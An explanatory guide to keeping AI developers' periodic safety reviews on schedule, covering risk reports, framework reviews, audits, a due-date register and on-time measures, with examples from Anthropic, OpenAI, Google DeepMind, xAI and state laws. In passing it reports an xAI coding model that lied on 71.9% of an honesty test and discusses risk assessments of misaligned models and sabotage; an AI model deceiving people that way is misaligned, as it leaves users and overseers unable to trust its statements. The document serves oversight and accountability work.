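# Keeping periodic safety reviews of AI developers on schedule

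## What periodic safety reviews are and how they slip

A periodic safety review is a check on an AI developer that is planned to recur. It may be a round of model tests, a risk report, a review of the company's safety rules or an audit, and the developer or someone else may carry it out. Developers promise some of these reviews voluntarily, and governments require others. The interval is the time allowed between one review and the next. Most promised intervals run from three months to a year.

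Most of the voluntary promises are in safety frameworks. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk from its models (biological weapons, large cyberattacks, AI systems that escape human control). *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) reports that twelve companies had such a framework in May 2025. It adds that few people can tell whether a company follows its own framework. Customers, governments and rivals cannot see what happens inside the company, and senior managers, board members and staff on unrelated projects may not see much more of it.

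### Four kinds of review

The most familiar kind of review is the developer's own model evaluation. Staff test a single model for what it can do (how far it would help a novice make a pathogen, for instance) and how it tends to behave. The developer then describes the testing and safeguards in a system card, a report published with the model. Evaluations vary widely in thoroughness. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice for the most advanced models on the EU market, developers run light, often automated tests at chosen points in a model's life. They also carry out a full risk assessment, at least before the model goes on the market.

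A periodic risk report covers the company as a whole. Under the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, each report describes the situation on a coverage date no more than 30 days before publication. It covers every publicly available model, plus any internal model that could pose significantly greater risks than the models in earlier reports. Anthropic must state how much risk remains after its safeguards and whether the benefits justify it. It must also review the previous report and list where its practice has since departed from what that report described. A system card contains much of the same material, but it is published with its model and does not have to correct the previous card. Risk reports can be long. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, the argument about misaligned models alone (models that pursue aims their makers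 did not intend) rests on eight numbered claims.

In a framework review, the developer checks whether the danger thresholds are in the right place and whether the promised safeguards would be enough. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, a template from a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, calls for this review at least once a year. Changes to a framework can matter as much as changes to a model, because the same test results can meet a threshold in one edition of the framework but not in another. One of Anthropic's thresholds used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make novel weapons. It now covers AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), a news article on the August report, Anthropic judged that its models may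 give people trying to make such weapons significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold.

Another kind of review is an outside audit of whether the developer followed its framework. Homewood and colleagues call this a compliance review and distinguish it from an adequacy review, in which someone judges whether the framework itself is any good. A developer with a weak framework could fully pass a compliance review. Anthropic has committed to commissioning a compliance review about once a year, limited to its main procedural commitments. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses "audit" more broadly, to mean that outsiders with deep access to non-public information verify a developer's safety claims and also measure its systems and practices against relevant standards.

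An outside review of a risk report can be mistaken for an audit. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) gives METR's assessment of one section of the August report. The reviewers worked solely from the internal version of that report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it redacted nothing and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Such a review is a useful second opinion on an argument, but it cannot establish whether Anthropic followed its framework, so anyone tracking the yearly audit should not count it as one.

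### Why a review at release is not enough

Release is the natural time to test a model, but developers often go on to retrain it, put it into new products and connect it to software that lets it act on its own for long stretches. *Frontier AI Auditing* says that an assessment at a single point in time "can quickly become outdated or incomplete".

Reviews can therefore also have triggers, which are events that require a review before the next scheduled date. Under METR's template, developers run lighter tests each time effective compute (a measure of training effort that also accounts for better methods) doubles, after each round of further training, before new teams get access, before the model gets new tools, and before it takes on significant internal work. They repeat the full assessment whenever the model's capabilities or uses change materially. According to CSET, a research centre at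 Georgetown University, the EU code is similar, in that the full process applies before a release and again before a significant update.

A review schedule based only on release dates would miss models that are never released. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes a system that Anthropic has no plan to release but that its staff use heavily for coding and other work. According to The Next Web, it is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, the other model used heavily inside the company, and has not gone through the full set of pre-release tests.

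Safeguards change too, sometimes without anyone noticing. Anthropic runs filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, those filters did not run on the platforms through which contractors give feedback on the models. Roughly 50,000 people had access, and they generated about 133 million exchanges. A software flag meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging. When Anthropic searched the transcripts, it found no clearly concerning misuse. But it had not considered these platforms as a source of risk in its February 2026 Risk Report, which came out while the filters were still off, and in August it raised its rating of the February risk from "very low" to "low".

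Testing a new model would probably not have exposed this fault, because it was in the infrastructure around the models. It is less clear whether the review schedule led to the discovery. Anthropic closed the gap in April, between the two reports, so something other than a due date may have prompted it. The schedule did give Anthropic an occasion to correct the public record. Anthropic also wrote that the discovery made it more likely that there are similar problems it does not know about, which is a fair argument for looking again.

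Many schedules combine fixed review dates with reviews triggered by set events, because each has a weakness. Homewood and colleagues warn that if reviews happen only after set events, problems can grow unnoticed in a long gap between events. With fixed dates, staff may behave better around the time they expect a reviewer.

### Five ways to miss a date

Northfield, an invented developer, has promised in its safety framework to publish a risk report every six months. The last one came out on 1 September, so the next is due on 1 March. The promise can fail in five ways.

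| Form | What happens at Northfield | What an outsider sees |
|---|---|---|
| Slippage: completion of a review after its due date | The report comes out on 10 April, 40 days late | Nothing on 1 March, then a report dated 10 April |
| Deferral: a decision to move a planned review to a later date | On 10 February managers move the report to 1 June, so that it can cover a model due in May | A notice with a new date and a reason, if Northfield announces the decision; otherwise nothing until June |
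| Lapse: a recurring review that has stopped although nobody formally ended it | No report on 1 March and none on 1 September; the staff have moved to other work | The promise still on the website, and an ageing last report |
| Curtailed review: a review finished on time by cutting its scope, depth or testing time | The plan was six weeks of testing from 12 January. Testing starts on 9 February, lasts nine days and leaves out cyberattacks. The report appears on 1 March | A punctual report, perhaps a thin one |
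| Rewritten interval: a change to the promise, so that nothing is late | On 20 February a new edition of the framework replaces "every six months" with "every twelve months", and the due date becomes 1 September | A new version number, a line in the changelog and no overdue report |

On 2 March, an outsider can't distinguish between slippage, an unannounced deferral and a lapse, because in all three cases the document is missing. They may need to wait for a second missed date before calling it a lapse with any confidence. The developer may even have a legitimate reason for not publishing. For example, METR's template calls for a full assessment of the most capable models on the market every six months, but excuses the developer if a more capable model will go on the market in less than a month.

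Some schedules include a grace period, a fixed time after the due date during which a review still counts as on time. With a 14-day grace period, a Northfield report on 12 March would be on time, and one on 10 April would still be late.

Delays also add up if a developer sets each deadline from the day it published its last report. Suppose Northfield does this with six-month reviews and is 40 days late every time. No single delay would look serious, but it would publish four reports in three years instead of the promised six.

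The curtailed review is harder to catch, because anyone who tracks only dates will record it as a success. To detect it, an outsider would need to know the planned scope and the actual number of days spent testing, and Northfield has no particular reason to disclose either.

Changing the interval poses a different problem, because the change may be justified. In 2024 Anthropic itself disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after a three-month interval ran out, and it extended the interval to six months. It explained that the shorter interval had led to rushed work and had pushed teams to test frequently rather than thoroughly. That is a respectable reason, but any extension, whatever the reason, means that work that would have been late under the old rule is on time under the new one. The fair way to judge Northfield's March report is against the promise in force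 in September, when the interval began.

What happens on 2 March depends on the rules that Northfield or the law set beforehand. A default rule specifies what happens automatically when a due date passes without a completed review. For example, Northfield might have committed to releasing no new model until the report is out. Escalation means passing the overdue review to people with more authority on a set timetable, such as to the chief executive after a week and to the board after a month.

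In auditing, a backstop date is a legal date by which an auditor must close and publish an audit, even if it is incomplete. If the auditor still has too little evidence to give an opinion by then, they issue a disclaimed opinion, in which they formally say so. A reader of a disclaimed opinion on Northfield would therefore learn that the audit had closed, but not whether the company had kept to its framework.

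### Why the review gives way

When a developer delays a product release, customers complain that week, and the developer may lose revenue or see a competitor launch first. A late safety review usually has no immediate consequences. If Northfield publishes its March report in April, it loses no sales. Any harm comes later, and people may never connect it with the late report.

*Frontier AI Auditing* describes a structural conflict of interest in which safety teams are pressured to narrow the scope of their work or sign off too early so that a launch can go ahead. Anthropic acknowledges in its own framework that work on reducing risk can run "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities", and it publishes its safety goals partly to give that work higher priority. Homewood and colleagues expect companies to resist any review that could delay a release. Reviews also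 take up staff time and management attention, and they can produce embarrassing findings, which a company avoids as long as the review is unfinished.

Making the date firmer does not settle the matter, because then the squeeze falls on the contents. Before Anthropic published its August report it had one of its own models criticise the draft. The company accepted the criticisms as fair and said that, given more time, fuller treatment of two of them would have been worthwhile. It published anyway. (Few readers would have preferred to wait until Christmas for a perfect version.)

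Several parties care when a review happens, for different reasons. Inside the developer, the people launching a model want the review finished quickly, while the safety team wants time to do it properly. An outside evaluator has to book staff months ahead, and a late review may overlap with the next client's. The board needs the findings before it can challenge a decision to release. At Anthropic, the reports also go to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body that has been able to request an outside review of them since April 2026. Regulators need a report to inspect, and the public, who cannot test safeguards themselves, can at least see whether one was published. Homewood and colleagues note that some companies define acceptable risk by comparison with what their competitors have already deployed, so a missing review at one developer leaves those companies unsure whether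 their own risk is acceptable.

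## Listing the reviews a developer owes and when they are due

A review can be called late only if it has a due date, and developers' policies almost never include one. A typical policy states an interval, such as "every 3-6 months", but readers have to find the starting date elsewhere. For some reviews, the policy says only something like "regularly". A register of due dates is a table that records each date and how it was worked out, so that two people checking the same developer reach the same answer.

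Each row covers one duty. It records the exact wording, the edition of the policy or law, the event that starts the clock, and the earliest and latest dates that follow from that event. It also records who carries out the review, who sees the result and whether anyone can enforce the duty. The edition matters because someone who read only the newest text would not know what the developer had promised when a given interval began. Anthropic, for example, issued versions 3.0, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy between 24 February and 26 May 2026, and version 3.4 took effect on 8 July.

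Developers make some promises outside their policies. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it committed to writing a sabotage risk report (an analysis of how a model might undermine the people using it) for every later frontier model that clearly exceeded that one. It published such a report for Opus 4.6 on 10 February 2026. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy introduced Risk Reports covering the whole company. Anyone who makes the natural assumption that these replaced the sabotage risk reports should record it in the register, because otherwise the older promise is dropped without explanation.

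### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Under version 3.4, Anthropic promises to "publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months". The natural reading is that this interval runs from one publication to the next, not from one coverage date to the next. Anthropic introduced the coverage date, which can be at most 30 days before publication, in version 3.4, partly so that staff would not have to work in very recent changes at short notice. A change made just after a coverage date can therefore miss the report published 30 days later. If the next report comes six months after that, the public might not read about the change in a Risk Report for about seven months.

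Off-cycle analyses shorten that wait for the most important models. If Anthropic releases a model it judges significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis of the new model at release. For a model it uses only internally, it has 30 days to publish an analysis after determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. These analyses are separate from the Risk Reports, so publishing one doesn't reset the six-month deadline for the next report.

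The 30-day limit can allow a longer delay, because it runs from a determination that Anthropic makes in private and may make late. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared successive versions of the prospectus that Anthropic filed with the US securities regulator. In October the company warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration in its development until afterwards. In November it added that this had already happened. The admission concerns the overall pace of research, not any single model, but every deadline that runs from when a company notices something has the same weakness.

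Outside review of a Risk Report is even harder to list in a register. Anthropic must obtain a review whenever a report covers "highly capable" models and is "significantly redacted", meaning that readers of the public version could not meaningfully assess whether they agree with its conclusions. A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the policy's threshold for automated AI research. That threshold is met if, for example, Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double the baseline rate, plausibly in large part because of automation.

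Zinner reports that on 10 November 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, its system card for Mythos 5.2 had concluded, with some uncertainty, that the model did not meet it. Anthropic has therefore not named a model that crosses the threshold, but the duty to get an outside review depends on which models a report covers, so it is unclear whether one is due. The cautious choice is to list "outside review due with the next Risk Report" and note the doubt, because reviewers need notice and it is easier to cancel a booking than to find someone at the last minute.

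In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Their view does not create the duty, because under the policy's wording only Anthropic's own conclusion does.

When a review is required, Anthropic sends the report to the reviewer within a week of submitting it to its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and asks the reviewer to comment publicly within 30 days of receiving it. If the reviewer agrees to that pace, the comments should appear within 37 days of the submission to the board.

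The commitment to a yearly compliance review is loose. Anthropic promises to "commission" a third-party review "on approximately an annual basis", so it could commission one in February, receive it in September, and still keep that promise. The policy doesn't commit Anthropic to publishing the result. Anthropic will also "regularly" review its own implementation of the policy. By contrast, it must give its board quarterly updates on staff reports of possible noncompliance, and anyone with access to the board papers could check whether it has done so.

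### A worked row

Anthropic published its first Risk Report on 24 February 2026, the day version 3.0 took effect. Counting three and six calendar months from that date puts the next report between 24 May and 24 August. The row would read as follows:

- **Duty and wording:** Risk Report, "every 3-6 months"
- **Source:** Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.0 at the start of the interval and version 3.4 at the end
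- **Clock starts:** publication of the previous report, 24 February 2026
- **Window:** 24 May to 24 August 2026
- **Earliest coverage date:** 25 July, if the report appears on 24 August
- **Who reviews:** Anthropic's experts draft the report; the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, approve it
- **Who sees it:** the board, the Trust and at least 200 employees in full; the public with redactions
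- **Binds:** no, voluntary

Only 24 August is a deadline. The May date is when the window opens. Nobody is likely to object to a report published early, in April, but it would bring the next deadline forward.

The register should also include the counting rule. Six calendar months from 24 February is 24 August, but someone who treats six months as 180 days will get 23 August. A day's difference hardly matters for safety, but it can decide whether a report counts as late. When Anthropic disclosed its three-day overrun in 2024, it acknowledged that its definition of the interval had been ambiguous.

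The coverage date shows why the row needs two editions. The 30-day allowance did not exist on 24 February, but it did by 24 August. The deadline did not move because the interval stayed the same length. When the next report arrives, the register's keeper closes the row and opens another from the new publication date. The next Anthropic report came out in August, so the window for the one after it opened in November 2026 and closes in February 2027.

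### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, has two frameworks in force at once. They produce quite different rows.

The older one, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), sets out how the company handles the most severe risks. Its main text ties testing to deployments instead of dates. Every covered model goes through automated tests before deployment, and an internal Safety Advisory Group then decides whether to accept the results or ask for a deeper investigation. The framework also covers systems that OpenAI deploys only internally, if they substantially advance what AI agents can do. But OpenAI reviews its list of tracked risks "periodically or when we learn significant new information" and reassesses its tests "as needed", so the framework's wording doesn't give a due date for either review.

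The register should include one event: an OpenAI model reaching "Critical", the highest danger threshold in the company's framework. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. In August 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a rewrite was under way. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the company's Astra model met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and it still linked to the April 2025 framework. An expectation is weaker than a promise, but this one was tied to a specific event, and a register that omitted it would not prompt anyone to ask about the update.

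OpenAI published the newer document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, on 28 May 2026 to explain how it meets legal requirements in California and the EU. OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of its approach. It will assess the newer framework at least once every 12 months, counting from the "Effective Dates" of the California law and the EU Code of Practice, and will publish any material update, with reasons, within 30 days.

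The California law took effect on 1 January 2026, so that assessment is due by 1 January 2027. The effective date of the voluntary EU code is less clear, because the EU rules behind it began to apply on 2 August 2025 but the European Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. OpenAI's first EU assessment was due in August 2026 or is due in August 2027, depending on which date OpenAI means. The register should show August 2026 until OpenAI specifies another date.

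Every six months, OpenAI will also "determine whether to update" the model reports for its most capable models. A model report sets out a model's risks and safeguards. OpenAI will consider an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if a more capable model is less than a month away, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU Code. OpenAI therefore owes a decision every six months, and it may well decide to do nothing. An outsider who sees no new report can't tell whether OpenAI decided against one or forgot to decide, so whoever keeps the register should ask for a dated record of the decision.

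The framework sets no dates for lighter tests, which happen "from time to time". It also has no schedule for the summaries of internal-use risk that California requires, so those dates have to come from the law.

### What the laws add

Company frameworks served as a foundation for the laws in California and New York and for the EU AI Act, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, a research centre on AI governance. Much of the legal part of a register therefore repeats the voluntary part, but with government enforcement.

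California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, applies its periodic duties to developers that build the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must review their published frameworks at least once a year. If they make a material change, they have 30 days to publish the new text and their reasons. "Once a year" is a little ambiguous, since a company that reviewed its framework in January 2026 and December 2027 would have done one review in each calendar year, 23 months apart. The safer reading is that each review is due within twelve months of the last, which is close to the reading OpenAI has adopted.

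SB 53 also requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, including models they never release. The summaries are due every three months "or pursuant to another reasonable schedule" that the developer sends the office in writing. The law does not define "reasonable", so a developer could propose a summary every six months or after each major internal deployment, and the three-month deadline would then no longer apply.

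This clause is hard for outsiders to track because the summaries go to the state and are exempt from public-records requests, so neither the documents nor the agreed schedule need ever become public. The words "any assessment" leave another gap. Read literally, they require a developer to summarise the assessments it has made, but they don't specify what it owes for a quarter in which it made none. Someone inside the company should enter three months as the default and replace it only on seeing the letter to the state. Someone outside should enter "schedule unknown" and avoid calling a summary late.

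New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish a framework and review it every year. Its 72-hour limit for reporting critical safety incidents belongs in a separate list of duties triggered by events. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring large developers to have annual independent audits from 2028. On the loosest reading, an audit at any time in 2028 would satisfy the first year's requirement, so 31 December 2028 can be listed as the latest due date until a developer sets its audit year. A developer will not be able to drop these audits by editing its own policy, as Anthropic could with its yearly compliance review.

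Signing the EU Code of Practice is voluntary, but it gives a developer a recognised way to show that it complies with the AI Act. The code's safety chapter contains two recurring duties. Under Measure 1.3, a developer assesses its framework every 12 months, counting from the day it put the model on the EU market, or sooner if it has reason to think the framework or its own compliance has materially weakened. Under Measure 7.6, it gives the Commission's AI Office an updated model report at least every six months for its most capable models, subject to exceptions like those in OpenAI's framework. The six-month duty mainly affects models that stay near the top of a developer's range for half a year. A company that replaces its flagship every few months may seldom owe an update, because each new model comes with its own report.

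Register keepers should take this wording from the Code itself, since METR (2025) warns that its template may not fully adhere to it.

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI each have their own framework. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) provides for an update at least once a year, and earlier if there is reason to think that the framework or the company's adherence to it has materially weakened. For all three companies, the register can start with the yearly framework review and the internal-use summaries, which California requires whatever interval a company chooses for itself. If a company's framework sets a shorter interval, the earlier date is added to the register. The EU rows differ by company. Google signed the whole Code, while xAI signed only the safety chapter, which contains the periodic reviews. Meta declined to sign, so it does not owe the Code's reviews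 as such, but it has to show compliance with the AI Act in some other way.

### Which promises bind

A company policy is not always voluntary, because SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework and comply with it. A promise can therefore become legally binding by appearing in the document that the company designates as its framework. For OpenAI, that document is the Frontier Governance Framework, so the 12-month assessment in it is legally binding, while the "periodic" reviews in the Preparedness Framework probably are not.

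Anthropic has made a similar division. It describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and addresses laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi relays a critic's complaint that Anthropic's compliance framework is weaker than its main policy and contains nothing binding on internal deployments. If the critic is right, the three-to-six-month Risk Report may be the most informative review in the register and one of the easiest to abandon.

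*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an earlier post by thezvi, called the policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments" because Anthropic can change it at any time. That is a fair description of its legal force, but changes need the board's approval after consultation with the Trust, and Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect, so it can't withdraw the promise quietly. The same post counts the periodic Risk Reports among the soft commitments that seem to matter most.

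### The register

The table covers the recurring duties and the main triggered ones. Italics mark wording that does not fix a date.

| Duty | Source | Interval | Who reviews | Who sees the result | Binds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Report | Anthropic, policy 3.4 | Every 3–6 months | Company experts; chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve | Board, Trust, staff; public with redactions | Voluntary |
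| Off-cycle analysis | Same | At release of a *significantly more capable* model; within 30 days of *determining* that an internal model poses significantly greater risks | Company | Public | Voluntary |
| Outside review of a Risk Report | Same | With any report that covers *highly capable* models and is *significantly redacted* | Independent reviewer | Public | Voluntary |
| Procedural compliance review | Same | *On approximately an annual basis* | Third party | Not specified | Voluntary |
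| Internal review of the policy's implementation | Same | *Regularly* | Company | Not specified | Voluntary |
| Capability tests | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Before each covered deployment; methods reassessed *as needed* | Staff and Safety Advisory Group | Leadership; public summary for major deployments | Voluntary |
| Review of tracked risks | Same | *Periodically* | Company | Not specified | Voluntary |
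| Framework assessment | OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | At least every 12 months from the laws' *Effective Dates* | Company | Boards see material updates; public within 30 days | Yes, through SB 53; EU part through the Code |
| Decision on updating model reports | Same | Every six months | Company | Not specified | Through the Code |
| Lighter model tests | Same | *From time to time* | Company | Not specified | Weakly, if at all |
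| Framework update | Google DeepMind, September 2025 edition | At least once a year | Company | Public | Voluntary, above the legal minimum |
| Framework review | California SB 53 | At least once a year | Developer | Public, if the text changes materially | Law |
| Summary of internal-use risk | California SB 53 | Every three months *or pursuant to another reasonable schedule* | Developer | Office of Emergency Services | Law |
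| Framework review | New York RAISE Act | Yearly, from 2027 | Developer | Public sees the framework | Law |
| Independent audit | Illinois SB 315 | Yearly, from 2028 | Outside auditor | The developer, at least | Law |
| Framework assessment | EU Code, Measure 1.3 | Every 12 months, or sooner on *reasonable grounds* | Developer | AI Office | On signatories, as a route to legal compliance |
| Updated model report | EU Code, Measure 7.6 | At least every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions | Developer | AI Office | On signatories, as above |

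### Giving vague promises a working date

The phrases in italics need different treatment. "Approximately" at least comes with a number, so a register can set a working date. For Anthropic's compliance review, it could count from the start of version 3.0 and enter 24 February 2027, with two months' tolerance on either side. The row should say that the register keeper chose both the starting point and the tolerance. If the review has not begun by May 2027, the keeper has grounds to ask Anthropic about it, but not to accuse the company of missing a deadline.

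"Regularly", "periodically" and "from time to time" don't specify an interval, so it is better to leave the due date blank, record when the developer last carried out the review, and ask it to name the next date. Any date it gives is in effect a deadline. If it won't answer, the blank cell and the growing time since the last review are still accurate, whereas an invented deadline would not be.

"As needed" and "as appropriate" depend on somebody's judgment, so it helps to record who makes that judgment and which events should prompt it. For OpenAI's tests, these events might include a serious incident or a new technique for drawing out a model's abilities. When one occurs, the register keeper can ask that person for a dated decision, even if the decision is that no review is needed.

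Some rows have more than one owner. OpenAI assigns compliance in the United States to OpenAI OpCo LLC and compliance with the EU Code to OpenAI Ireland Limited, whose board oversees the risks for EU purposes. A single framework assessment might serve both, but each company needs its own due date and a named person who will notice when that date passes.

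## Checking whether reviews happened on time

Once a register lists a due date, an outsider can check whether the review appeared by then. The work is mostly clerical, but a checker can easily judge a company by the current version of its policy instead of the one that applied at the time, or accept a document just because it has the right title.

### The procedure

1. Work out the due date from the policy or law in force on the day the interval began. Do this before looking for the review, because otherwise it is tempting to pick whichever reading suits the date that turns up. Anthropic keeps its old editions online, several of them with the changes marked. For companies that don't, a web archive often has a copy.
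2. Find the document and its date, and confirm the date with a news story or blog post from the same week, since a company can alter its own web page later. Record the publication date, the coverage date and the date of any revision separately.
3. List what the company promised to cover (which models, which risks, which tests) and tick off what the document contains.
4. Compare the policy edition at the start of the interval with the edition at the end. An edit can move the due date, reduce the scope or raise the threshold for a worrying result. Judge the review by the older text, and note whether the newer text would give a different verdict.
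5. Choose a verdict from the table below.

| Verdict | When it applies |
|---|---|
| On time | A document with the promised scope appeared by the due date, or within the grace period if there is one |
| Late | A document with the promised scope appeared after that |
| Curtailed | A document appeared by the due date but leaves out part of the promised scope |
| Missing | The due date has passed and there is no document |
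| Disputed | The company complied on one reasonable reading of its promise and fell short on another |

A review can be late and curtailed at once. "Missing" is provisional, because the review may still appear and become late.

Some duties should get no verdict, because the company never set a date or never promised to publish the result. The entry for these is "not checkable" rather than "missing".

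Before settling on "missing" or "disputed", the checker should ask the company and record its answer with the date.

### Three measures

The simplest measure is the share of reviews completed on time:

Share on time = reviews completed in full by their due date ÷ all reviews that fell due in the period

The denominator of the on-time share has to include reviews that never appeared. Otherwise a company that published one report on time and abandoned the next five would score 100% instead of 17%. Curtailed reviews count in the denominator but not in the numerator. If it is disputed whether some reviews were on time, it is best to calculate the share twice, once counting all the disputed reviews as on time and once counting none of them.

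This share treats a delay of one day like a delay of one year, so the checker also needs to know how late each review was:

Days overdue = completion date − due date (or zero, if the review was early)

For a review that is still outstanding, today's date replaces the completion date. Any average should include outstanding reviews, because they often have the longest delays.

Neither measure shows how old the public's information is. For that, the checker can use:

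Age of the latest valid review = today's date − coverage date of that review

A review is valid if it covered what the company promised and the company has not withdrawn it. If a report has no coverage date, the publication date has to be used instead.

The measures can conflict. Suppose Northfield's report is due on 1 March but comes out on 10 April, describing the company as of 15 March. It is 40 days late, but on 1 May its information is only 47 days old. If the report had come out on time with a coverage date of 30 January, its information would be 91 days old by then. The late report gives readers more recent information in May, but leaves them without a new report from 1 March to 10 April.

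### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic's Risk Reports are among the easiest reviews to check, because the company states how often they are due and publishes them. By early December 2026 it had published two.

The February report came out on 24 February and was the first under version 3 of Anthropic's policy, as the company noted in the introduction. The next came out on 14 August, according to The Next Web, and SiliconANGLE published *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) that evening. A blog post from the following day, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), confirms that the August report was the company's second and gives its length as 186 pages.

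The six months ended on 24 August, so the report was ten days early. The exact start date in February doesn't affect whether it was on time, because a later start would have meant a later deadline. The next report is due by 14 February 2027.

In February, Anthropic promised that a Risk Report would cover all publicly deployed models "at the time of its publication". Version 3.4, which took effect 37 days before the August report came out, allowed a report to describe the company as it was up to 30 days before publication. The August report used all 30 days and covers the company as of 15 July. It could therefore leave out any model Anthropic released to the public between 15 July and 14 August, which the February text would have required it to cover.

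The fairest entry is "on time", with a note that a policy edit during the interval allowed the report to leave out up to a month of releases. Anthropic disclosed the edit, which changed the coverage date, in the August report's section on policy changes since the previous report. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that a month's lag would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems "like quite a while".

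During the same interval, Anthropic also revised its threshold for automated AI research, on 2 April and again on 8 July, and its threshold for novel weapons, on 26 May. In February it had promised comments on each report from "separate internal reviewers", but by July it promised only to "solicit comprehensive internal feedback", which doesn't clearly require anyone separate from the drafters.

Some edits made the policy stricter, so a checker who lists only the edits that loosened it will mislead readers. For example, Anthropic must now disclose every redaction in the public version, and the Trust gained the power to request outside reviews.

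Thezvi expects that if a model technically crossed a threshold but seemed harmless, a leading developer would change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. If a developer changes a threshold a few weeks before a report, the report can still be on time, but readers can't compare its conclusion directly with the previous one.

It is easy to misjudge whether METR's outside reviews of these reports were on time. METR (2026) published its review of one section of the February report on 8 May, 73 days after the report. The review by Jurkovic and colleagues came out on 20 October, 67 days after the August report. Both gaps exceed the 30 days that Anthropic asks for, but that period starts when the reviewer receives the report, which may not be on the publication date.

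The policy did not require either review. Anthropic had not concluded that any model in the reports was highly capable, and thezvi notes that the Trust had not asked for a review of the August report. The right entry is "not owed", with the publication date.

METR's May review also shows the value of saving a copy of each document. METR published an original and an updated version of the review, and expected Anthropic to revise the public February report in line with the update. Someone who downloads the February report today may therefore not get the text Anthropic published on 24 February.

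On 5 December 2026, the August report was 113 days old measured from its publication date and 143 days measured from its coverage date. The coverage date is better for judging how much may have changed.

### Anthropic's yearly compliance review

There is no public sign that Anthropic has completed the third-party review of whether it follows its own procedures. Its log of policy updates contained no announcement of one as of the 26 May 2026 entry. In a July summary of its voluntary commitments, Anthropic (2026) lists outside model testers and an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which covers its system for managing AI, among its external assessments, but neither is a review of whether the company followed its Responsible Scaling Policy.

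Whether the review is overdue depends on the starting point. Counting from version 3.0 gives the working date of 24 February 2027, but this favors Anthropic by letting its own rewrite restart the schedule. Anthropic had already promised these reviews in version 2.0, which took effect in October 2024. Someone counting from then would have expected one review around October 2025 and another around October 2026.

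The review is still rated "not checkable" because Anthropic never promised to publish it. The company could resolve most of the uncertainty by stating when it last commissioned a review and who carried it out.

### xAI's final framework

xAI, which makes the Grok models, provides a clear case of lateness, although the promise was for a single document and not a recurring one. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, the major US developers promised world leaders that they would maintain safety frameworks and follow them. That account comes from Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog that tracks changes to these policies.

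xAI published a draft in February 2025. According to Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, the draft applied only to unspecified future models and did not explain how the company would choose and carry out safeguards. xAI had until 10 May, a deadline it had set itself, to publish the final version. The day passed without one, and a fuller framework appeared in August.

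Gallagher says the framework was published in August but doesn't give the day, so it was between 83 days overdue (if published on 1 August) and 113 days overdue (if published on 31 August). Gallagher calls it six months late, counting from the earlier deadline attached to the Seoul promises. Both figures can be right, so any claim about lateness should include the due date it is measured from.

The February draft shows why the scope check matters. Someone looking only for a document called a framework would have marked the Seoul deadline as met, but Gallagher describes the draft as largely placeholders, so the review was curtailed at best.

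Checking dates can't establish whether a company follows what it has published. xAI's August framework had a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. One week later, Gallagher reports, xAI released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time. The company argued that the rule did not apply to a model designed for coding. A compliance review might have tested that argument.

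### Google's Gemini reports

Google's record raises the question of when to start counting the time a developer takes to publish a safety report. In 2023 the company promised the US government that it would publish a safety report for each significant public model release, but it did not say how soon. It opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 and published the model card, its version of a system card, on 16 April.

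Google replied to criticism of the gap by calling the release experimental. It told reporters that it had already tested the model for safety and planned to publish the card when the model became generally available. The model became generally available in June, so the card was about two months early by Google's standard, but 22 days late counting from the day the public could first use the model.

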